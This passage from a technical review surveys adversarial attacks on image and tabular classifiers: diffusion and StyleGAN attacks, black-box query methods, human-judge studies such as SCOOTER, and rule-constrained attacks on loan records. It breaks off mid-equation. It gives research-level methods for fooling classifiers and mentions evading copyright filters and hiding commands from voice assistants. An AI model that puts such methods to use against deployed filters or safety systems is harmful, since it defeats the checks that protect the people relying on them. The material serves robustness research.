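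Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023), in *OMG-ATTACK*, trained a generator to alter images in ways that a discriminator would accept as real, while limiting the average change per pixel. They made images to fool undefended networks, then tested them on networks trained on fast gradient sign examples. The attack changed the predictions for 99.3% of MNIST digits, 64.6% of traffic signs and 38.9% of bird photographs. PGD images, also made to fool undefended networks, changed the predictions for 6% to 17%.

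The MNIST result is the least convincing. The limit allowed an average change of 0.3 per pixel before clipping, more than twice the average brightness of an MNIST image. Bar Tal and colleagues acknowledge that some changes were easy to see. The discriminator tests only whether an image looks real, so it can't confirm that the image still shows the same class. The defence was also weak because its training examples came from a one-step attack on a fixed, undefended network.

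Stronger evidence comes from the latent attacks by Xiao, Lin and their colleagues, which directly targeted PGD-trained networks and fooled them on most images. Direct attacks on standard networks have continued to succeed at high rates, but the share of attack images that transfer from one network to another has ranged from a few percent to nearly all. These later tests, from 2020 to 2024, mostly used small networks or narrow tasks, so they don't establish how often the same searches would fool the much larger image models of 2025 and 2026.

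## Attack experiments with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate much better images of most ImageNet classes than GANs did. Stable Diffusion, which several recent attacks use, was trained on a vast collection of captioned web images and can reproduce almost any photograph. It also builds an image in many small steps, and an attacker can intervene at each of them, whereas a GAN generates an image from a latent code in one pass.

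During training, developers mix a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 and the image disappears. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise in $x_t$, which also gives an estimate of the clean image at any stage:

$$\hat x_{0|t}=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t) .$$

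An attacker needs an estimate of the finished image because ordinary classifiers can't reliably classify a noisy, half-finished one. Early in the generation process, though, this estimate is blurry.

### A product of two distributions

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an adversarial example as a random draw from a distribution. For an original image $x_{\text{ori}}$ and a wrong class $y_{\text{tar}}$, the attack samples from

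$$p_{\text{adv}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}},y_{\text{tar}})\;\propto\;p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_{\text{tar}})\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}}).$$

The factor $p_{\text{vic}}$ is proportional to $e^{-c\,L(x,\,y_{\text{tar}})}$, where $L$ is the attacked classifier's loss for the wrong class, so $p_{\text{vic}}$ is large for images that fool the classifier. The factor $p_{\text{dis}}$ is large for images close in meaning to the original. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two factors.

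If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve centred on the original image, the method reduces to an ordinary attack that penalises straight-line distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the samples then have the same distribution as those from a noisy form of gradient descent on the usual objective. Their innovation is to replace the bell curve with a generative model. For each MNIST digit, they trained a model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of that digit, so the choice of transformations determines which changes count as preserving the class. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion model on the one photograph being attacked and relied on it to vary the picture without changing its content.

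The formula does not refer to the true class, so if both factors are large for an image that really shows the wrong class, the sampler will produce it. Samples from $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone were indistinct shapes for a standard MNIST network but clearly legible digits of the target class for an adversarially trained one. Attacks on a robust classifier are therefore more likely to change the image's actual class. In an attack on an adversarially trained network with the bell curve as the second factor, most of the "1"s took on the form of the target digit.

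The learned model did better. The researchers adjusted the settings so that human annotators still recognised about 90% of the digits. With these settings, the attack fooled the adversarially trained network every time, because the procedure rejects failed samples. The same images fooled an undefended network of the same design 61.4% of the time and a standard ResNet 24.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% and 10.2% for PGD.

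### Guiding the denoising steps

To sample from the product with a diffusion model, Zhang and colleagues spread the first factor over all $T$ denoising steps. Each step normally draws the next image from a bell curve with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta(x_t)$. The attack draws it from approximately

$$\mathcal N\Big(\mu_\theta(x_t)+\tfrac{c}{T}\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,g,\;\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\Big),\qquad g=-\nabla L(\hat x_{0|t},y_{\text{tar}}).$$

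The diffusion model produces a slightly cleaner image, and the attack shifts that image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class. AdvDiff (2024) also adds the classifier's gradient to the sampling steps, but it starts from random noise instead of a photograph and adjusts that noise as well.

The attack used gradients from ResNet-50 and was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Raising $c$ from 5 to 20 increased its success rate against ResNet-50 from 84.5% to 91.3%, and its average success rate against eight other networks, three of them adversarially trained, from 51.6% to 59.6%. Natural Color Fool, which changes only colours, achieved 94.2% against ResNet-50 and averaged 66.2% against the other eight, but people found its changes much easier to spot.

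*SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why an image from a guided diffusion model can still be implausible. According to the paper, attacks such as AdvDiff act mostly in the last denoising steps, because earlier images are too noisy to give an accurate gradient. By then the image's content is already set and the model is only refining details, so the attack leaves local patterns that resemble ordinary adversarial noise, with few steps left to remove them.

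An attacker could instead compute the gradient through all the denoising steps and optimise the starting noise. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, warn that it is then hard to tell whether the attack has fooled the classifier or the denoiser. The optimised noise may make the denoiser draw something other than what the text requested. If it draws a "6" when asked for a "5", for example, a classifier that answers "6" is correct but would be counted as fooled. Hu, Wang and colleagues' method estimates the finished image in one to four large denoising steps and computes the gradient through those. It also limits how much the attacked image can differ from the one the generator would have produced without the attack.

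### Editing the code of a photograph

Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, not in pixel space. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use this autoencoder and leave out the denoising altogether. They encode a photograph $x$ and then adjust its code $z$ to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb E_{t}\big[L\big(t(\mathrm{Dec}(z)),y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{|\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon,\,0\}.$$

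The first term rewards a high loss for the true class $y$, averaged over random resizing and cropping $t$, so that the attack still works when classifiers preprocess their inputs differently. The second penalises pixel changes larger than $\epsilon=16/255$. Every ten steps, the attack also slightly blurs the change to the code, which suppresses visible artefacts.

These images, optimised against ResNet-50 alone, fooled eight other networks 88.7% of the time on average. The rate was 71.3% on ViT-B/16, one of the eight, which is a transformer with a very different design. The best pixel attack in the comparison averaged 82.2% on the same eight networks and 49.5% on ViT-B/16. Most of the latent attack's changes are smooth and cover large areas, which may be why they depend less on the details of one network.

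However, a decoded image may not be a plausible photograph. Stutz and colleagues described a handwritten character with ten numbers, whereas Stable Diffusion uses 4,096 to encode a 256-by-256-pixel picture. Its code is more like a compressed picture than a list of meaningful properties, and most possible codes don't correspond to any photograph. The denoiser has learned which codes do, but this attack doesn't use it.

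An ablation by Shaar and colleagues shows the gap. The success rates in the table are averages over nine networks, including ResNet-50. The pixel change is the root-mean-square difference from the original image on the 256-step scale, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual automatic score for generated images. FID measures the distance between bell curves fitted to the features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images, so lower is better.

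| Version | Success rate (%) | Pixel change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode, no attack | 10.2 | 12.8 | 34.6 |
| Optimise the code only | 96.8 | 25.9 | 122.1 |
| Optimise the code, with blurring | 82.0 | 18.1 | 85.0 |
| Full attack | 89.9 | 19.7 | 96.9 |

Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack produced a "success" about one time in ten. The networks may have already misclassified some of those photographs, but the result shows why a latent attack needs unattacked reconstructions as its baseline. The full attack also broke its own limit of 16 steps per pixel value. Its root-mean-square change was almost 20, which would be impossible if every pixel value had stayed within that limit. Pixel attacks usually enforce such a limit exactly, so larger changes may account for part of the latent attack's lead.

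The attacked pictures also looked altered: in a small test, people took only 19% of them for originals, compared with 91.5% of clean pictures. DiffAttack, which does run the denoising process after altering a photograph's code, had 57% of its images taken for originals, but they fooled the eight unseen networks only 45.9% of the time.

### Changing named attributes

The denoiser compresses its input to a small set of features and then expands it again. SemDiff, by Dai and colleagues, edits the features at the narrowest point, $h_t$, because earlier work had found directions there that correspond to properties such as smiling.

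Each denoising step combines a prediction of the clean image, $P_t$, with a term $D_t$ that points back towards the current noisy image. Shifting both would cancel out the edit, so SemDiff shifts only the first:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\Delta h_t)\big)+D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)+\sigma_t\epsilon_t,\qquad \Delta h_t=\sum_i w_{it}\,F_i(h_t,t).$$

Here $\alpha_{t-1}$ plays the same role as $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ earlier, and $\sigma_t\epsilon_t$ is optional fresh noise. Each $F_i$ is a small network that produces one attribute, and $w_{it}$ is its weight.

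To train the network for "smiling", SemDiff uses CLIP, which places pictures and text in a common space. Let $\Delta T$ be the step from the text "face" to the text "smiling face", and $\Delta I$ the step from the unedited picture to the edited one. Training minimises

$$1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|},$$

which is zero when both steps point the same way. Further terms keep the edit small and steer the attribute towards a version that misleads the classifier. The attack then optimises the weights of several attributes together, with a penalty on large weights, since one attribute alone often needs such a large weight that the picture changes too much.

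Dai and colleagues tested their attack on four tasks using celebrity faces, animal faces and ImageNet pictures. They report that it succeeded more often than earlier diffusion attacks and made less noticeable changes. Each change corresponds to a named property, so a developer can see which property misled the classifier.

But SemDiff changes attributes that were chosen because they are related to the class. For a classifier that sorts faces into male and female, they include bushy eyebrows and a strong jawline. If the attack adds both to a generated woman's face until the classifier labels it male, many viewers might also see a man. Because the face is generated, there is no real person's record to check. SemDiff relies on a second classifier to preserve the original class, as Song, Kushman and colleagues did with their GAN.

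### Estimating the gradient from queries

Guided sampling needs the classifier's gradient, which an outside attacker doesn't have. Many attackers therefore use a substitute model, but the result depends heavily on which model they choose. DiffAttack's 45.9% on unseen networks came from a ResNet-50 substitute. It reached 74.2% in another experiment that used the newer ConvNeXt as the substitute and a different set of targets.

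Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, published in November 2026, estimate the gradient from the classifier's output probabilities instead. Their most effective method tries $q$ random directions $u_k$ and computes

$$\hat g=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{q\,\eta}\,u_k ,$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class and $\eta$ is a small step. A direction that raises $S$ gets a positive weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The attack encodes a photograph, adds noise for the last five of 20 diffusion steps, and then denoises it again, adjusting the latent code before the first step and after each one.

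They also steer the denoiser with text. Diffusion models commonly compare the noise they predict with and without a description, and exaggerate the difference to bring the image closer to the description. The attack adds a second description, $c_{\text{tar}}$, which names the classifier's current second choice:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+w\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_{\text{ori}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]+s\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_{\text{tar}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

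Prompt search is an alternative that leaves out the second description and slightly changes the numerical form of the original one. The table gives average accuracy over eleven ImageNet classifiers. APA-GC was the strongest attack that used a substitute model.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4 | 65.4 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
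| Latent changes | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Latent changes | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| Latent changes and prompt search | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |
| Latent changes and wrong-class text, $s=2.5$ | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

Adversarial training gave little protection. With 720 queries, latent changes alone cut the average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks from 83.2% to 9.6%.

The unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8, so the latent attack barely changes it. In a separate test on two classifiers, increasing the limit on the latent change lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4% but raised the FID only from 57.7 to 59.9. The pictures may well still look like photographs, but FID doesn't measure whether each one still shows what it should. An attack that turned every cat into an equally realistic dog, and every dog into a cat, could leave the score unchanged.

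This matters most for the last row of the table. The weight $w$ was 2.5 in all experiments, so at $s=2.5$ the generator gives the wrong class as much weight as the right one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can introduce features of the competing class, and they measure accuracy against the original label without asking people what the images show. At lower settings, images probably seldom change class completely, since ResNet-50 still classified 85.2% of them correctly with $s=1.5$ and no latent changes.

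Most of the attack's strength comes from small changes to all the latent values at once. A version that changed one value at a time left accuracy at 79.6% with the smaller query budget. In the published examples, the successful attacks mainly altered fine textures, such as a licence plate or rough ground. These changes are more like pixel noise than a change of pose or weather.

### Searching over written instructions

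Changes of weather and scenery are what Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for. Their attack, from September 2026, works entirely through written editing instructions. A language model that can also see images, Gemma 4 E4B, proposes three edits to a photograph: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to materials or colours. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries them out, and the attack scores each instruction $p$ by

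$$J(p)=\max_{k\ne y}F_k(x_p)-F_y(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is the edited picture, $y$ its true class and $F_k$ the classifier's confidence in class $k$. A positive score means that the classifier is wrong. The language model sees which edits did best and worst before it proposes the next three. The attack also joins instructions together and keeps a combination if its score is higher.

With at most 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the classifier. Successful attacks needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The best earlier query-based method in the comparison succeeded on 82.6% of pictures with ResNet-50 but on less than 50% with five newer designs. However, that method was built for small pixel changes, while the editor can repaint the whole scene. Pictures edited to fool one classifier fooled others about half the time.

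Some instructions also worked on new photographs. Song, Go and Jung applied them unchanged to 21,500 other pictures of the same classes, and the classifiers got 42% to 44% wrong on average. These error rates include pictures the classifiers would have misclassified anyway, often 15% to 25% for ordinary ImageNet models. Instructions found without the structured search produced error rates of 27% to 31%, so the search added 12 to 15 percentage points.

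The language model that proposes the edits also checks that the main object is preserved and that the edit looks plausible. This check suits broad categories better than ImageNet's narrow ones, which include separate classes for the red fox and the Arctic fox. An instruction to give a red fox a white coat and put it in the snow changes only colour and background. The animal is still plainly a fox, but "Arctic fox" is now a reasonable answer. The researchers count an attack as failed if the instruction names the class that the classifier predicts, but this rule wouldn't catch an instruction that describes a white coat without mentioning the Arctic fox.

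### Altered road scenes

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, May 2026) attacks MapTR, a model that draws lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from the pictures taken by six cameras around a car. MapTR isn't a classifier, so its errors are missing or invented lines. The correct output is a map of the road, which a generator can take as an input.

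The attack encodes the camera images, changes the encoding, adds noise for the last 6 of 20 diffusion steps and denoises the result. The denoiser receives the true road map as a condition, which is meant to keep the layout fixed while shadows, wet patches and surface texture change. An optional CLIP term steers the changes towards descriptions such as "a road with shadows".

In 100 scenes, the diffusion attack reduced the average number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44. PGD on the pixels removed more, leaving 2.28. When the aim was to add false boundaries, the diffusion attack added 1.88 per scene, whereas PGD reduced the count.

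Wang and colleagues used two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to rate whether the scenes looked realistic. The models rated 79.9% and 84.4% of the diffusion attack's scenes as realistic, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% of the clean scenes and 52% and 28% of the PGD scenes. Both models ranked the attacks in the same order, but their ratings of individual pictures often differed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers note that kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers are "yes", which may explain the low values but doesn't make the individual ratings reliable. The ratings also didn't cover whether the altered pictures still showed the same road layout.

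Redrawing the scene may itself confuse MapTR. The main results can't rule this out because they compare attacked scenes with the original camera pictures, not with scenes redrawn without an attack. A test on three scenes suggests that the effect of redrawing could be large. With the smallest change to the code, MapTR lost 45.5% of its detections, although the reported pixel change was only about two steps on the 256-step scale. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder rarely reproduces a photograph that closely, so the reported pixel change is probably the difference between attacked and unattacked redrawings. If so, either a tiny adversarial change removed nearly half the detections or the redrawing itself removed many of them.

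A test on a closed road used real photographs instead of generated images, and the true map was known because the road's layout didn't change. Two team members chalked rough outlines of the attack's ground patterns onto the asphalt and recorded the road again. MapTR no longer detected the central divider with one pattern, and with the other it drew a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist. But the test covered a single stretch of road, and the clean and chalked recordings were made at different times of day, so a change in the light could have contributed to the errors.

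## Studies with human judges

In most experiments with colour changes, GANs and diffusion models, an attack counted as a success whenever the classifier's prediction changed, although only people can reliably check whether the image still shows its original class.

Norm-limited attacks still need human judges, because the limit doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its class or looks unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that makes an MNIST digit look like a different digit while changing no pixel by more than 0.3. People agreed on a new label for 21% of the results. At a limit of 0.4, the figure was 37% for the program and 88% for images that the researchers altered by hand. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested appearance with a survey in which 330 people looked for adversarial noise in bird photographs. They spotted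 changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time and changes of 4/255 more than half the time, but missed most smaller ones. The participants had already seen examples, so casual viewers would probably notice less. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel $p$-norm matched human perception.

### Class, realism and visible editing

Researchers can ask people what an image shows, whether it looks like a real photograph, or whether someone has edited it. An image can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A picture of a horse on purple grass still shows a horse, although it has obviously been edited. A generated portrait may look like an unedited photograph but no longer show the sex recorded in its label.

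The result also depends on whether judges see the original image. A wall changed from white to beige looks ordinary by itself, but the change is noticeable next to the original.

Zhang and colleagues report "human annotation" success rates for both MNIST and ImageNet, but the rates measure different things. For MNIST, five people named the digit, and 92.6% of their answers matched the original class. For ImageNet, people saw the original and the attacked picture together and had to pick the edited one. They chose wrongly in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on the attack's strength, whereas random guessing would be wrong in 50%. The ImageNet test shows that people often noticed the editing, but not whether they still recognised the object.

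People can agree on the class of an image that doesn't look natural. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched a GAN's input codes for pictures that two adversarially trained networks labeled differently. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. An individual's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

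Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched participants' answers 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made with it. The design forces the average to be about 50%, because the two networks used for each picture always classify it differently and each answer matches exactly one of them. A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They matched participants' answers 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Participants couldn't answer "neither", so even these figures may overstate how clearly the pictures showed either class.

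### A StyleGAN attack that keeps the label

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked human judges separate questions about class and realism. Their attack uses StyleGAN, an image generator with two sets of variables. In a picture of a bedroom, the style variables control the viewpoint, furniture and colours, while the noise variables control fine details. The attack starts from a generated picture and changes one set of variables in small steps, following the sign of the classifier's gradient. It stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the picture, usually after two to ten steps, and does not limit how much the pixels may change.

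One study used 4,800 attacked pictures of cars, cats and ten kinds of scene, half with altered style and half with altered noise. Three online workers chose a label for each picture from a list, and the majority vote matched the true label for 99.2% of the pictures (98.7% for style and 99.7% for noise).

This is strong evidence that a search through a generator's variables can fool a classifier without changing the class. The rate is higher than the 87% to 89% that Song, Kushman and colleagues found for digits made to fool certified networks. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Poursaeed and colleagues attacked undefended classifiers and used broad classes that are hard to confuse.

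In another test, workers judged whether pictures were real or generated, and the attacked pictures convinced them almost as often as the unattacked ones. The workers called 74.7% of the unattacked StyleGAN pictures real, compared with 74.3% of those with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered style.

The workers also saw 2,400 real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how many of these the workers called real. A figure of about 75% would mean the generated pictures were as convincing as photographs, while 95% would mean workers could often tell them apart. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that its adversarial images look indistinguishable from natural ones.

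### How SCOOTER measures visible editing

SCOOTER, the framework by Fazlija and colleagues, tests whether people notice that an attack has edited a photograph. In symbols, its definition starts from a photograph $x$ with one correct label, which the classifier $f$ gets right. An altered version $x'$, made without a norm limit on the pixels, is an unrestricted adversarial example if

$$\begin{aligned}
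&\text{the class survives:} && h(x')=h(x),\\
&\text{the classifier is wrong:} && f(x')\neq h(x'),\\
&\text{the editing is imperceptible:} && \big|\mathbb{E}[r(x')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x)]\big|\le\Delta .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the label that people give $x$ most often, $r$ is a person's rating of how edited an image looks, and $\Delta$ is the tolerance. The second average covers unedited photographs from the same source.

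The study measured how edited the images looked and how often the classifier's prediction changed. Participants were not asked what the images showed, so the results can't establish whether the edited images still belonged to their original class.

Fazlija and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, so that faint noise would seldom fool it. They selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly with high confidence. Each showed only one ImageNet object and had no visible watermark, filter or other editing.

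Participants were recruited online and had to be fluent English speakers who said they weren't colour-blind. They then had to answer five colour-vision questions correctly and find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks: three grossly distorted pictures and three pictures containing a written instruction. Anyone who failed two of these was excluded. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained in the analysis.

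In total, 346 people completed the study, with a separate group for each of six attacks. Each person rated 50 unedited photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). This produced 34,600 ratings.

SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2. An attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule out such a difference in both directions. An ordinary significance test would not be enough to show this, because when it finds no difference between the averages, the images may be equally convincing or the study may be too small.

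The margin of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and calculated how each group rated the unedited photographs. The group averages differed from the full experiment's average by at most 0.19, so the choice of participants alone could produce a gap of at most about 0.2. The simulations also suggested that 50 participants per attack were enough. An earlier plan in *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) called for 690.

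### Six attacks and their ratings

The three colour attacks were the hue and saturation shift of Hosseini and Poovendran, the colourisation attack of Bhattad and colleagues, and Natural Color Fool. The three diffusion attacks were DiffAttack, AdvPP by Zhang and colleagues, and ACA, which searches Stable Diffusion's latent space. In the table, the success rate is the share of photographs on which the attack fooled the robust ResNet-50. The last column is the share of attacked images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, rated as edited.

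| Attack | Success rate (%) | Human rating, attacked | Human rating, unedited | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1 |
| Colourisation | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5 |
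| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the margin. Gaps this large make it very likely that people can see a difference, though failing an equivalence test doesn't prove this by itself.

Newer attacks weren't always less visible. The hue and saturation shift, the simplest attack, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack and the other two colour attacks. Natural Color Fool often tinted the whole picture, while DiffAttack smoothed textures and garbled written text. ACA produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. Checking whether people still see the original class is therefore most important for ACA, since some of its 42.8% success rate may come from pictures that people would also label differently.

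Participants who saw AdvPP or ACA images also rated the unedited photographs lower. They spent about eight seconds on each image, compared with about six in the other groups. Less obvious editing apparently made people more suspicious of all the images, so the gap between the ratings of attacked and unedited images is more informative than the rating of the attacked images alone.

Using a robust classifier may have made the attacks more visible, because they had to change the images more. Fazlija and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether an image also fooled standard networks and how edited it looked. But those images were still made to fool the robust network, so this result doesn't show how visible an attack on a standard network would be.

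The side-by-side test by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence on this because its images were made to fool a standard ResNet-50. People mistook the original for the edited picture in 25% to 31% of cases for AdvPP, 16.9% for the colourisation attack and 2.6% for Natural Color Fool, all well below the 50% expected from guessing. But a side-by-side test is harder for an attacker to pass, so some of the images might have looked unedited on their own. The three attacks rank in the same order in SCOOTER.

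The most visible attack in SCOOTER fooled the classifier most often, and the least visible fooled it least often. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success and imperceptibility are unrelated, but six attacks are too few to rule out a trade-off. A seventh attack fits the low end of this pattern. It optimised images against several other networks, and only 3.6% of those images fooled the robust ResNet-50. Fifty further participants rated the successful images −0.52 on average and unedited photographs 0.49, so this attack failed the test too.

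### GPT-4o and automatic scores

A SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, whereas GPT-4o can rate all of that attack's images for about $5. The researchers gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for the human participants. It rated 95.8% of the unedited photographs as real and flagged about nine in ten images from four of the attacks, but it flagged only 61.4% of the ACA images and 29.5% of the AdvPP images. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale. GPT-4o is therefore useful for rejecting an obviously visible attack before paying for a human study, but a favourable rating from it doesn't show that the attack would fool people.

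Standard image-quality scores did worse at matching human judgments. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them, Natural Color Fool ranked first, although people found it the easiest to spot. One of the eight was a version of the Fréchet distance, which many diffusion attack papers use as evidence of realism. Lower values are supposed to be better, and Natural Color Fool scored 147 while AdvPP scored 1,865. Sample size may explain part of this reversal, because the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets of images, and AdvPP had only about 240 successful images, compared with more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

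Scores that compare each attacked image with its original avoid this problem, but they also matched human ratings poorly. The best of the 15 scores the researchers tried had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift and less than 0.3 for every other attack. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a much higher correlation of 0.94 between people's judgements and a distance computed by a neural network. That study compared seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. A score can reflect how visibility rises with an attack's strength and still be poor at identifying the images in which a single attack is most visible.

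### What attackers need from an image

SCOOTER refutes the claim that people can't tell the images these attacks produce from unedited photographs, at least when the attacks target a robust classifier. It doesn't show that the attacks are harmless, because its participants were told to look for editing and to count unusual colours as a sign of it. Someone scrolling through pictures isn't looking for editing, and even a viewer who notices strange colours may still recognise the object easily.

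Many attackers don't need to hide their editing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The stream has to remain watchable, but viewers will accept cropping, a large border or even a recording of a television screen. They want the evasion to succeed, and nobody compares the stream with the original. For this kind of attack, the relevant question for human judges is whether they can still recognise the content. The paper found no compelling real case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be completely indistinguishable from the original.

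Other attackers must avoid suspicion but don't need to match a particular original. The paper's example is a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent to the people in a room but gives a command to a voice assistant. The equivalent for images is a picture that a human moderator would accept as ordinary. The StyleGAN pictures come closer to this than the images in SCOOTER, but it is impossible to tell how close without the missing figure for real photographs.

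Visible editing matters more for claims about the data manifold. If people can reliably tell attacked images apart from real photographs in the same source, the attack has added something that such photographs seldom contain. The classifier's mistakes on those images may be real and useful to an attacker, but they are weak evidence that it would fail on images that stay on the manifold.

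## Attack experiments on tabular records

The studies with human judges all used images. People can tell little from a table row, so researchers who attack tabular classifiers use written rules or statistical tests to decide whether an altered record is plausible. Both can rule out impossible records, but neither shows that a record has kept its true class.

### Why norms fail for tables

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications. An attack changed a classifier's prediction from "no default" to "default" by raising the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, extending its term from 24 to 31.3 months, and lowering the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. The paper calls such changes minor yet realistic, but people cannot become younger, and the loan is now almost twice as large, so "default" could be the right prediction.

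A norm combines the changes to all columns into one number, so columns measured in marks, months and years first need a common scale, and the choice of scale determines which changes count as small. Categories such as "rents" and "owns" have no natural distance. Programs usually give each category its own column, with 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Switching categories then changes two columns by 1, a straight-line distance of $\sqrt2$, whether the two categories are nearly the same or completely different. A slight change to a number adds far less distance. In *TabAttackBench*, when the attacks targeted neural networks, four of the five typically changed most of the numerical columns but almost none of the category columns in two mainly categorical tables.

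A norm also does not account for the rules that records must obey. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) examines 53 studies and describes several such rules. Some apply to a single column, such as the rule that an age must be a whole number in a sensible range. Others link columns, such as one requiring total debt to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. An attacker who lowers the mortgage debt must also lower the total, or a simple validation program will reject the record.

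Even a valid change to one field can change the true class. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". A lender may then be right to refuse the loan.

Mathov and colleagues require an altered record to be consistent, meaning likely enough given its original class, and feasible, meaning that the fields an attacker can't change keep their values. Feasibility is easy to check, but for a real table nobody can calculate the probability that consistency depends on. Twenty columns with ten possible values each allow $10^{20}$ different records, so even a million rows give almost no direct evidence of how likely any one record is.

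The attack therefore uses a neural network, trained to capture how the columns relate to each other, that converts each record into a list of continuous numbers called an embedding. The attack penalises alterations that move the embedding far and limits how many fields can change. Many tabular classifiers are collections of decision trees, which provide no gradient, so the attack targets a substitute network built on the embedding and relies on the altered records also fooling the real classifier. The embedding makes consistent records more likely but can't guarantee them.

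### Attacks that follow written rules

An attack can enforce the rules of a table directly if they are known. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) combined two such attacks, CAPGD and MOEVA, into a stronger one called CAA.

CAPGD extends PGD. As Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, explain, it turns each rule $\omega$ into a penalty that the attack subtracts from the classifier's loss $L$. For the debt rule, the penalty could be the difference between the stated total and the sum of the two debts. If $\Omega$ is the set of all rules, each round computes

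$$\begin{aligned}
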